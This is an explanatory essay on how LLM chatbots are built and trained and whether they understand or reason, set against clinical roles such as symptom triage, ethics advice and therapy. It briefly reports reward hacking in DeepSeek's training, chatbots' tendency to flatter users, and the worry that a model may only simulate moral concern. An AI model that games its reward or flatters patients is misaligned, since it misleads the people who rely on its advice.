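# Whether conversational AI systems understand and reason, and whether they can be trusted in ethically sensitive clinical roles

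## What is a chatbot doing when it answers a patient?

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language. Current chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on neural networks called large language models (LLMs). Engineers first train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to converse and carry out tasks. Much of the clinical literature calls such products "conversational AI". More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT a question about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and the answers often read as if someone had understood the question and thought it over. Philosophers, computer scientists and clinicians disagree about whether chatbots actually understand or think, and about how much that matters when the person asking is ill.

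### From message to reply

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, "An hour ago I suddenly got the worst headache of my life. Should I go to hospital or wait and see if it passes?" A headache like hers can have a harmless cause, but it can also come from bleeding around the brain, which can be fatal within hours. Her survival may therefore depend on whether the reply tells her to go or to wait.

The program first cuts her message into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then maps each number to a vector, a long list of values that roughly encodes what the token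 might mean.

At this stage the vector for "passes" is the same whether the message concerns headaches, exams or buses. The network then uses a mechanism called attention to adjust each vector to its context. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. In the patient's message, attention can carry information from "suddenly" and "worst" into "headache", and from "headache" into "it". The network repeats the operation through many layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains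 that individual heads can specialise, for instance in linking a pronoun to its noun.

After the last layer the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the reply so far is "With a headache like this you should", and the candidates for the next token are "go" at 0.70, "call" at 0.28 and "rest" at 0.02 (the numbers are invented). Separate software then picks one, either by always taking the most probable token or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, about one patient in fifty will read "you should rest". Developers can make the most probable token even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature, T, below 1. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T at 0.5, "go" rises to 0.86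 and "rest" drops below one in a thousand.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so a 200-word reply takes more than 200 rounds. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing the probabilities a model has learned with any single sample from them. One reply about a headache, whether excellent or dreadful, is a single sample.

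### How training sets the probabilities

The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. These differ from the attention weights above, which the network computes afresh for every message. In pretraining, the network processes passages from websites, books, articles and computer code, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty at each step is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if P was 0.5, and 0.11 if P was 0.9. An algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. A network predicts text about sudden headaches better if its weights carry some information about haemorrhages, so training puts medical information into the model without anyone entering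 it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. Given the patient's message, a base model might add a second paragraph of symptoms in her voice, because posts on health forums often continue that way.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the language model generated replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights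 to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues aimed to match the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. Companies have since brought in specialists for medical questions. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and researchers turn the physicians' comments into rubrics for judging whether an answer is accurate, clear and suitably cautious.

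This later preference training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the picture some people have of it as a polite mask over a neutral machine. The sympathetic opening, the question about other symptoms and the advice to call an ambulance all come from the same set of probabilities. If raters prefer warm and careful answers, the model will learn to give such answers whether or not it understands them.

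### Reasoning models

Many current chatbots use a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For the headache, it might write that the onset was sudden, list possible causes, and flag haemorrhage as the one that needs immediate attention before it makes a recommendation. These steps consist of tokens like any other output, and each token is added to the input used to generate the next. Millière and Buckner point out that this lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps, which a single pass through the network could not handle.

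The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of how such training works. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model called R1-Zero, which generated 16 attempts at each question. Software checked the final answers, comparing them with the known result in mathematics and running test cases for computer code, and also checked that each attempt put its reasoning in the required place. Each attempt's reward r then gave an "advantage":

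A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The reward did not depend on the content of the intermediate steps. Even so, the attempts grew longer, the model began to check its work and try alternatives, and the word "wait" suddenly became frequent. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card gives a similar but much shorter outline of reinforcement learning.

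There is no answer key for a question like "Should I stop chemotherapy?" For general questions of this sort, DeepSeek's researchers used reward models, one of which was trained to score helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another language model. They used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because they had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which a model's scores rise without its answers getting better. A patient's question may combine something that can be checked, such as whether one drug interacts with another, with something that can't, such as whether another round of treatment is worth it to her.

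### What tools and memory add

A chatbot's weights stay fixed while it answers. They hold what the model learned about headaches in training, which Lin calls parametric memory. The patient's message and the conversation so far are in the context, the text the model receives as input, and are available only as long as they fit there. Products add a store outside the model. If a note that the woman takes a blood thinner were saved there, the model could use it only after the product copied it into the context.

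Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and the data from their phones and watches. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using them. OpenAI cautions that the records may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. When a reply begins by mentioning a patient's blood thinner, it may feel to her like the attention of a doctor who knows her case, but mechanically, a line from her record has only been added to the model's input.

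Tools work in much the same way. The model outputs a request, such as a web search or a database query, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the context. Tools can improve performance considerably. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without the tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A claim about what "the AI" can do for patients therefore needs to specify the whole product, including its tools and settings.

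### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given test. A child asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier may answer "neither" because she understands that a kilogram of anything weighs the same, or because she has heard the riddle before. If she only remembers the riddle, she will say "neither" again when the question is changed to one kilogram of metal and two of feathers. Millière and Buckner mention that language models able to solve advanced mathematics failed variations of this question, though the study they cite dates from 2023 and newer models may well pass.

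A model's training text may contain the test, or something close to it, so good performance can overstate competence. Performance can also understate competence, as when a child who knows what a kilogram is misreads the question.

### Four clinical roles

In the headache question, the chatbot advises a patient, which is already an ordinary use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of the users found the information unhelpful, but that figure measures satisfaction, and a falsely reassured patient may be satisfied for some time. The ethical difficulty is that patients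 often act on the answer with no clinician to catch a mistake. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the previous 30 days because of what an AI told them, which it projects to about 14 million US adults. Some of those visits were no doubt unnecessary, but the figure does not show how many.

A chatbot could also advise on ethical dilemmas. Hospitals already offer clinical ethics consultation, in which trained ethicists or a committee advise clinicians, patients and families. For example, a family may want a ventilator kept running when the doctors believe it only prolongs dying. No later scan or blood test will show that the advice was wrong, and the people who must live with the decision can fairly ask for the reasons behind the advice and for someone to be accountable for it.

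When a patient cannot speak, for example after a severe stroke, doctors usually ask relatives what she would have chosen. Relatives may not know, or may disagree. Some people have therefore proposed using a model to predict what an incapacitated patient would want, based on her records, her earlier statements or the choices of people like her. She cannot correct the prediction, and an error may end or prolong her life against her wishes. Even accurate predictions raise a worry, because a choice is not hers just because people like her typically make it.

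The therapist's role is sensitive because people come to therapy in distress, disclose what they have told nobody else, and may be at risk of suicide. In human therapy, the relationship is also part of the treatment. According to Pew Research Center, one in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), as do one in five adults under 30 (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In a survey by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, 16% of adults said they had turned to AI for mental health information or advice in the past year.

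Younger people have adopted chatbots fastest. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had sought advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share had received professional counselling. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told no one about it, and 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. RAND's researchers suggest that chatbots' tendency to flatter people may partly explain the high rating.

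Patients are using chatbots before anyone has settled whether these systems understand what they say. The woman with the headache reads that she should go to hospital now. That sentence could come from a system that in some sense grasps what a haemorrhage is and what may happen if she stays at home, or from one in which training has made those words probable after words like hers. She can't tell which from the advice, and asking more questions may not help, because either system could also produce a fluent explanation of haemorrhage. Millière and Buckner recommend controlled experiments with unfamiliar problems, and studies that intervene on a model's internal states to find out what drives its answers. What such evidence could establish depends on what one takes understanding to be. Whether a patient needs her adviser to understand, or only needs the advice to be right, is a separate question,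 and the answer may differ between a headache and a bereavement.

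## What would count as understanding or reasoning?

Someone who has memorised the symptoms of migraine can recite them, but a doctor who understands migraine can connect them to its causes and treatments. Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, but they disagree about what this "seeing" involves. Computer scientists do not agree either. Keyon Vafa, who tests AI models at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a machine to understand.

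*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sets out different accounts of understanding without defending one of its own. The framework is meant to help people who disagree about whether a chatbot understands find out whether they disagree about the chatbot or about what "understanding" means.

### The system and the target

A claim about machine understanding has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target. "AI understands medicine" specifies neither. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can specify the system:

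- A base system is a general technique or architecture, as in "Do large language models understand language?"
- A trained system is one particular model after training, such as GPT-4.
- An embedded system is a trained model with resources it can draw on while it runs, such as a search engine or a person's hints.
- A distributed system is a combination that may understand as a unit, even if no part of it does.

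If a person talks GPT-4 through a logic problem, one can ask whether GPT-4 understands the problem with help or the two understand it together.

In a clinic, it matters whether a claim is about a person working with a chatbot, one trained model, or language models as a class. A nurse working with a chatbot may recognise a haemorrhage that the nurse alone would have missed, but that success belongs to the pair and is weak evidence about what the chatbot would tell a patient at home. A serious mistake by one trained model is equally weak evidence about language models as a class. Many products also send each question to one of several models, so users may not know which one answered.

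### A table and a formula

Chen and colleagues compare two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of distances that someone has measured, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test LOOK-UP gives the right answer 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION can lose marks because the formula leaves out air resistance, which slowed the real objects behind the table.

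Suppose the table has entries for two and three seconds but none between them, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP cannot give an answer. A programmer could make it average the neighbouring entries, but even without air resistance, when those entries would be 19.6 and 44.1 metres, the average would be more than a metre too far. This is because distance grows with the square of time, a relationship that no entry in the table represents.

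On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation of it. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, so it understands falling objects better than LOOK-UP does, despite its lower score. This would be true even if the two programs had answered every question so far identically.

On an ability-based account, to understand something is to be able to do the right things with it. Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word can be identified with its use, and some philosophers extended this to the claim that understanding a word is being able to use it. Which program understands better therefore depends on which abilities count. If the only relevant ability is passing this test, LOOK-UP understands better, but AI researchers usually want success on new cases as well. Suppose the original test used only times in the table, and the examiners now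 add times that are not in it. If EQUATION still gets 76% right, it overtakes LOOK-UP, with no change to either program, once the new questions make up about 8.5% of the test, since LOOK-UP's score then falls to 0.83 × 0.915 ≈ 0.76.

The main difficulty for ability-based accounts is inferring what a system can do from what it did on a test. If EQUATION does well with steel balls, it may understand falling objects in general, or only compact ones that the air barely slows. Testing it with a feather would settle that, but the examiners have to think of that test. Scores also become less informative when developers train a system with a particular test in mind.

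### What has to be inside

Model-based accounts have a different problem: they must specify which internal properties matter and how anyone could detect them. Containing the right information can't be enough. A student may remember Newton's law of gravitation but misapply it every time, and few teachers would say that the student understands it.

Some philosophers therefore require the representation to be useful, for example for prediction. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets three conditions: the system contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, stable principles link that model to the target, and the model supports reliable prediction. A regularity is real, in his sense, if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every case. A table of a thousand distances is such a list, and the formula replaces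 it with one line. Understanding comes in degrees, because a system may capture some regularities and memorise the rest. Freeborn argues that neural networks often do understand their targets, but in separate pieces that each work locally and don't combine into a few general principles. He leaves language models for separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

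Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide understanding into three tiers. In the headache case, a model with conceptual understanding would connect "bleeding around the brain" with "subarachnoid haemorrhage" because it represents both as the same thing. With state-of-the-world understanding, it would also represent the fact that this patient takes a blood thinner. Principled understanding would require grasping the rule that connects such facts, in this case why blood thinners make a bleed more dangerous. EQUATION comes closer to having a principle than LOOK-UP, which has at most a stock of facts.

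*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) argues that a system can represent everything that happens in the thing it models and still fail to understand it. It uses Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a huge network of dominoes that works as a computer and tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one domino never falls. An observer who tracked every domino could report that none of its neighbours fell either, and could trace this back to the start, but would still miss the reason, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics, where a reader can check that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones without seeing why the lines come in that order.

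A defender of model-based accounts can reply that the observer had the wrong model, and that a better one would include the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstract fact may go into the model, the theory explains less and becomes harder to refute. This is a fair objection to researchers who count any internal map of objects and their states as understanding. It is a weaker objection to Beckmann and Queloz, who already reserve their highest tier for principles.

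### Causal history and experience

Some philosophers hold that the right representation or ability is not enough without the right history. Chen and colleagues describe an image-recognition system that labels a picture "class 949". The number is connected to strawberries only because the training pictures given that label showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Similarly, people who never met Napoleon can refer to him because they belong to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him.

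It is hard to say what kind of connection is close enough. Language models are connected to strawberries through the people who wrote about them, but critics ask for perception and action, or for an intention to communicate. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, raises a related worry. Requiring a close connection can also conflict with performance, because text written by machines sometimes makes a model better at its tasks while weakening its connection to the world. Of the two programs, LOOK-UP is directly connected to the objects someone measured, but that supports only a narrow understanding of those objects in those conditions. Chen and colleagues do not specify EQUATION's history. If a programmer copied the formula from a textbook, the program is connected to falling objects through the physicists who worked it out.

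Understanding may also require subjective experience. In an example Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she doesn't know the word. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen makes a similar point about rain in the Harvard Gazette. We assume that a person who says "It's raining" has felt rain, and she thinks genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not.

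There is no accepted theory of experience and no accepted way to measure it in a machine, so this requirement is very hard to apply. It also doesn't readily distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since presumably neither feels anything. Even in people, the feeling of having understood is an unreliable sign of understanding. And experience may only be the usual way people come to understand. Perhaps a person has to grieve to form a good internal model of grief, but the understanding consists of the model. If so, a system that acquired the same model in another way would understand grief too.

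Lin addresses the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, while human-like understanding involves a body and experience. Lin denies that language models have human-like understanding but grants that they have rich internal representations and can transfer what they have learned to new tasks. The distinction avoids some needless disputes, but it does not settle which kind of understanding a patient needs from a system.

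### Evidence of understanding

Evidence of understanding is distinct from understanding itself, just as a thermometer reading is distinct from the fever it indicates. On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability to do the right things, and a test samples that ability. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that.

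Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has found internal representations of anxiety's key features in the system. Dr A points to its excellent test results. Dr E considers how it was trained and how it interacts with the world, and Dr P considers whether it experiences anxiety. They could accept all of each other's findings and still disagree, because each has a different view of what understanding is. More data would not help them until they made those views explicit.

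This problem is easy to overlook when a model takes an exam designed for people. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge, experience and ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% without any experience of legal practice, and perhaps without the ability to generalise, which the exam is meant to detect. The same score may therefore be weaker evidence that the model understands the law.

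Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a good explanation is also weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person. If a doctor explains a disease well, we reasonably expect her to diagnose it well, because in people these abilities usually go together. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel, and different ones may produce the explanation and the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann compare the model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next panel. The jury delivers one verdict, but it can do so without any juror having understood the whole case. A bad answer is also ambiguous evidence, because other mechanisms may have overridden a sound one.

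Queloz and Beckmann think that a model's track record doesn't free doctors from asking whether it understands. In their example, a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case, and it suggests an unexpected diagnosis. Even if the model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, she can't tell from the score whether this case is among the 5% it gets wrong. She could check how it has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. So she needs to know how the model arrived at its answer, and in particular whether it was sensitive to the causes of the disease or only to words that tend to occur together. They argue that this amounts to asking whether the model understands, even if she doesn't use the word.

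The argument is strongest when the doctor has no other way to check the answer. Often she can check it, for example by ordering a scan, and if the scan confirms the diagnosis, she may not care what the model understood.

### A disease, a moral conflict and a patient

What counts as understanding depends as much on what is being understood as on the system. Understanding a disease largely means understanding causes and effects, including what would happen if something were different. A system that understands haemorrhage should be able to work out how the danger changes if the patient takes a blood thinner, or if her headache came on over three days rather than a few seconds. Doctors can check many such answers against what happens to patients, much as a physicist can check a predicted distance.

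A moral conflict is different. When a family and the doctors disagree about a ventilator, an adviser needs to know the medical facts, but also which facts count as reasons, for whom, and what would change the balance. If a nurse found a letter in which the patient refused ventilation, someone who understood the conflict would see at once why it mattered. An ability-based account is hard to apply here because there is no measured distance to check the answer against. A panel of ethicists could grade it, but they may disagree among themselves, and agreeing with a panel may not be the same as understanding the conflict.

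Understanding a particular patient is different again. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. They also imagine another woman, Alex B., whom the system has never met but who is so similar in the relevant respects that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. The question is whether the system understands Alex B. as well.

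The system has the same internal model and the same abilities whichever woman is talking to it. If we still want to say that it understands Alex and not Alex B., the difference has to lie in its history. That difference can matter in practice because people change, even though the system would help either woman equally well today. If Alex loses her job next week and tells the system, it will update its picture of her, and the picture may become wrong about Alex B. Staying in contact with a patient lets the system correct its picture of her, which resemblance alone cannot do.

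The same distinction applies when a model uses the choices of similar people to predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted. It may understand people like her quite well without having had any contact with her. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most for a mere tool, while history and experience plausibly matter more for therapists, teachers and companions. Whether a therapist has to feel anything is a separate question.

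### What reasoning is

Reasoning can be defined in the same way, for a system and a kind of problem. A system reasons about a problem when it reaches a conclusion by steps that depend on the content of the premises. *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) gives an everyday example: my keys are either in my bag or in my jacket; they are not in my jacket; so they are in my bag. If the second premise had been that they are not in my bag, the conclusion would have been that they are in my jacket. Someone who says "bag" because keys are usually in bags gives the same answer without having reasoned to it, so a right answer is only evidence of reasoning.

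In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Paul Boghossian makes a related distinction between arguments and inferences. An argument is a set of propositions made up of premises and a conclusion, while an inference is a thinker's move from one judgment to another. A parrot could in principle recite a valid argument without making any inference, so a valid argument on a screen doesn't establish whether the system that produced it reasoned to the conclusion.

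Boghossian's own account of inference requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. McHugh and Way object that small children and animals seem able to reason without having any concept of support. They also see a threat of regress. If "these premises support this conclusion" has to become a further premise, the thinker needs another judgment that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. But they still regard inference as something a person does, not merely as one belief causing another. A chatbot that met the definition above might therefore not reason in Boghossian's sense or in theirs.

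Some computer scientists want a definition they can use to design tests. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search for a connection between what is given and what is to be found, through intermediate concepts. Which step to take next and when to stop both depend on what the search has found so far. They cite John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that the mind reasons when it cannot compare two ideas directly and has to look for others to connect them. They contrast reasoning with memorisation, which reproduces text the system has seen, and with what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations. One of their example questions is where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, which a system can answer correctly using only the association between "people" and "populated areas".

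On this definition, whether a question calls for reasoning depends on who is answering. A model may have to search for the solution if it has seen only three similar problems, but may recognise the pattern if it has seen ten thousand. The definition also explains the interest in chains of thought, which let a model search longer when a problem is harder. This definition is narrower than the definition by steps. Finding the keys takes one obvious step and hardly any search, but most people would still call it reasoning.

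Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys definitions in the research literature and finds them unclear. Most describe something like logical and systematic thinking, and Højer argues that language models do not do this. A model maps a text to probabilities for the next token, and its training rewards it for matching the regularities in its data, which need not be logical. Højer would prefer to call the process "inference", in the statistician's sense of drawing a generalisation from data. (Confusingly, this is the word Boghossian uses for reasoning.)

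Language models do map texts to probabilities, but this doesn't establish the conclusion, because such a mapping could follow the logic of a problem closely or ignore it. Queloz and Beckmann make the same point about mathematical descriptions in general, which fit a model that solves a problem by a sound general method just as well as one that relies on a fragile shortcut.

Højer also proposes a way to measure how similarly a model responds to logically equivalent prompts. The model should assign nearly the same probabilities to what comes next. The measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a patient's question gives "go" 0.70, "call" 0.28 and "rest" 0.02, and a rewording with the same meaning gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The distance is (0.10 + 0.07 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.10, where 0 would mean that the rewording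 made no difference. A model that gave everybody the same advice would also score 0, so Højer adds a second condition, that the model assign a high probability to conclusions that follow from the premises.

### "Genuine" as opposed to what?

Many disputes about chatbots concern whether their understanding or reasoning is "genuine". The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that the similar word "real" gets its meaning from what it rules out. Philosophy Now's *Austin and Reality* explains that asking whether some milk is real makes sense only in a suitable setting, such as when the alternative is a drink made from oats. "Genuine reasoning" also needs an alternative, which may be recalling a memorised answer or processing without consciousness. Distinguishing reasoning from each of these requires largely different evidence.

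*The Specification Trap* (2025) compares a table that lists "2" as the answer to "1+1" with a calculator that works it out, and applies the comparison to ethics. A system trained to produce answers that score well may simulate concern for moral reasons while its internal workings track only the score. In situations unlike those in training, it would then act differently from a system with real concern. The paper acknowledges that it offers no criteria for telling real concern from a sophisticated simulation in a given system.

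Reasoning is most often contrasted with pattern matching, but Studdiford and Lupyan's *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with this contrast. They tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often got this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. They answered 71% of all questions correctly, and the same questions were hard for many models. By altering the activity of artificial neurons inside the models, the researchers found that neurons responding to specific content, such as the objects mentioned, contributed more to the human-like pattern of answers than neurons responding to the abstract structure of the problem.

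Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in models. The evidence for people is indirect, because nobody altered their neurons. The more accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% right) and GPT-5.2 (87%), also resembled people less. But if people do reason about everyday situations by matching patterns, a definition of reasoning that excludes pattern matching will exclude much human reasoning. A more useful question is which patterns a system responds to. A chatbot that sends every patient who uses the word "headache" to hospital is matching a pattern, and so is one that responds to a sudden onset, unusual severity and use of a blood thinner, and changes its advice when one of these changes.

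## Can a system trained on text grasp what words mean?

A chatbot may change its advice when a patient adds the word "sudden", but critics have long argued that such a system can do this without knowing what the word means. The best-known arguments for this view appeared between 1980 and 2021, and the first two predate large language models by decades. The critics disagree about what such a system lacks, so a reply that answers one argument may not answer another.

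### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discussed programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story does not include whether he ate it, but a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale could still produce the correct answer, that he did not. It could do this because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

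Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but a set of rules in English tells him which shapes to hand back when he receives certain others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the shapes he hands back "answers". In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well, but he understands only the English ones.

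Searle argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. A program consists of operations on symbols that it distinguishes only by their shape, and a person could carry out all the operations of a Chinese-speaking program without understanding any Chinese. In Searle's phrase, the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that there are rules for arranging them but they aren't about anything.

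He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines that do. He thought the brain produces understanding through its particular biology, and left open whether some other material could produce it too.

The most common objection is the systems reply, which holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If someone insists that a subsystem in his head understands it, Searle asks what reason there is to think so apart from the correct answers, since the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough.

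That is a fair complaint, but it shows only that his opponents have not proved their case. The man's ignorance would show that the system doesn't understand either if nothing inside a person could understand something that the person doesn't, but defenders of the systems reply reject that assumption.

Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle says this robot reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then changes the story so that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera and some of those he hands back move its legs. In the story, he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

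In another reply to Searle, the program simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. But if the pipes copy the whole pattern of activity and still lack understanding, then understanding must come from something else about brains, which he does not specify.

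A person could also do a language model's arithmetic by hand. For a model with 100 billion weights and one multiplication per weight, producing a single token would take more than 3,000 years at one multiplication a second. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns what is possible in principle, but it is a reason to be wary of intuitions about a man with a rule book.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models defeat Searle's argument altogether. Searle's rules relate shapes only to other shapes, whereas a language model's word vectors reflect the properties of things. In a toy version with two dimensions, lethality and speed, "rattlesnake" sits at (8, 3), "scorpion" at (5, 2) and "tiger" at (10, 10). Rattlesnake is therefore closer to scorpion, at a distance of √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2, than to tiger, at √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3. Real models use thousands of unlabeled dimensions.

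This is a real difference from Schank's program. But the man in the room could calculate with those coordinates too, and he could not tell from (8, 3) that it concerned a snake. Nonzero adds that models which also process images can recognise an apple through a phone's camera, and so connect the word with the fruit. Searle's answer to the robot reply applies here too, because the picture would reach the man as more numbers. The defender therefore still needs to argue, as the systems reply does, that the network as a whole may understand what a person doing its sums would not.

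Some of the disagreement is about consciousness. Roger Penrose, in a 2022 debate quoted in *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi), argued that understanding in the normal sense requires awareness. The paper disagrees, arguing that meaning has its own structure, made up of relations between concepts that shift with context, and that a system can work with this structure without experiencing anything. It accepts that the original Chinese Room understands nothing, because the room's rules contain no model of that structure, but holds that language models have one. It also proposes that the mathematics of quantum theory describes the structure of meaning, a much more speculative claim that the case for understanding without consciousness does not depend on.

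Searle's original argument does not rest on consciousness either, and his 1980 paper mentions it only in passing. He later linked understanding to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject this link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

### Symbols and the things they stand for

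In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it by relying on that language and on experience of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts. A person with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to the next.

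The argument starts from the premise that a symbol system manipulates symbols by shape, so any meaning they have comes from the people who interpret them, as with the words in a book. Defining a symbol in terms of other symbols doesn't solve this, because those symbols need meanings too. At least some symbols must therefore be connected to things by a means other than definition, and Harnad proposes perception. In his account, a learner first forms internal copies of what horses look like, then picks out the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features.

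Most words don't need a perceptual connection of their own. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" through perception can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and may recognise a zebra at first sight. "Subarachnoid haemorrhage" could presumably acquire its meaning from simpler words for blood, brains and position.

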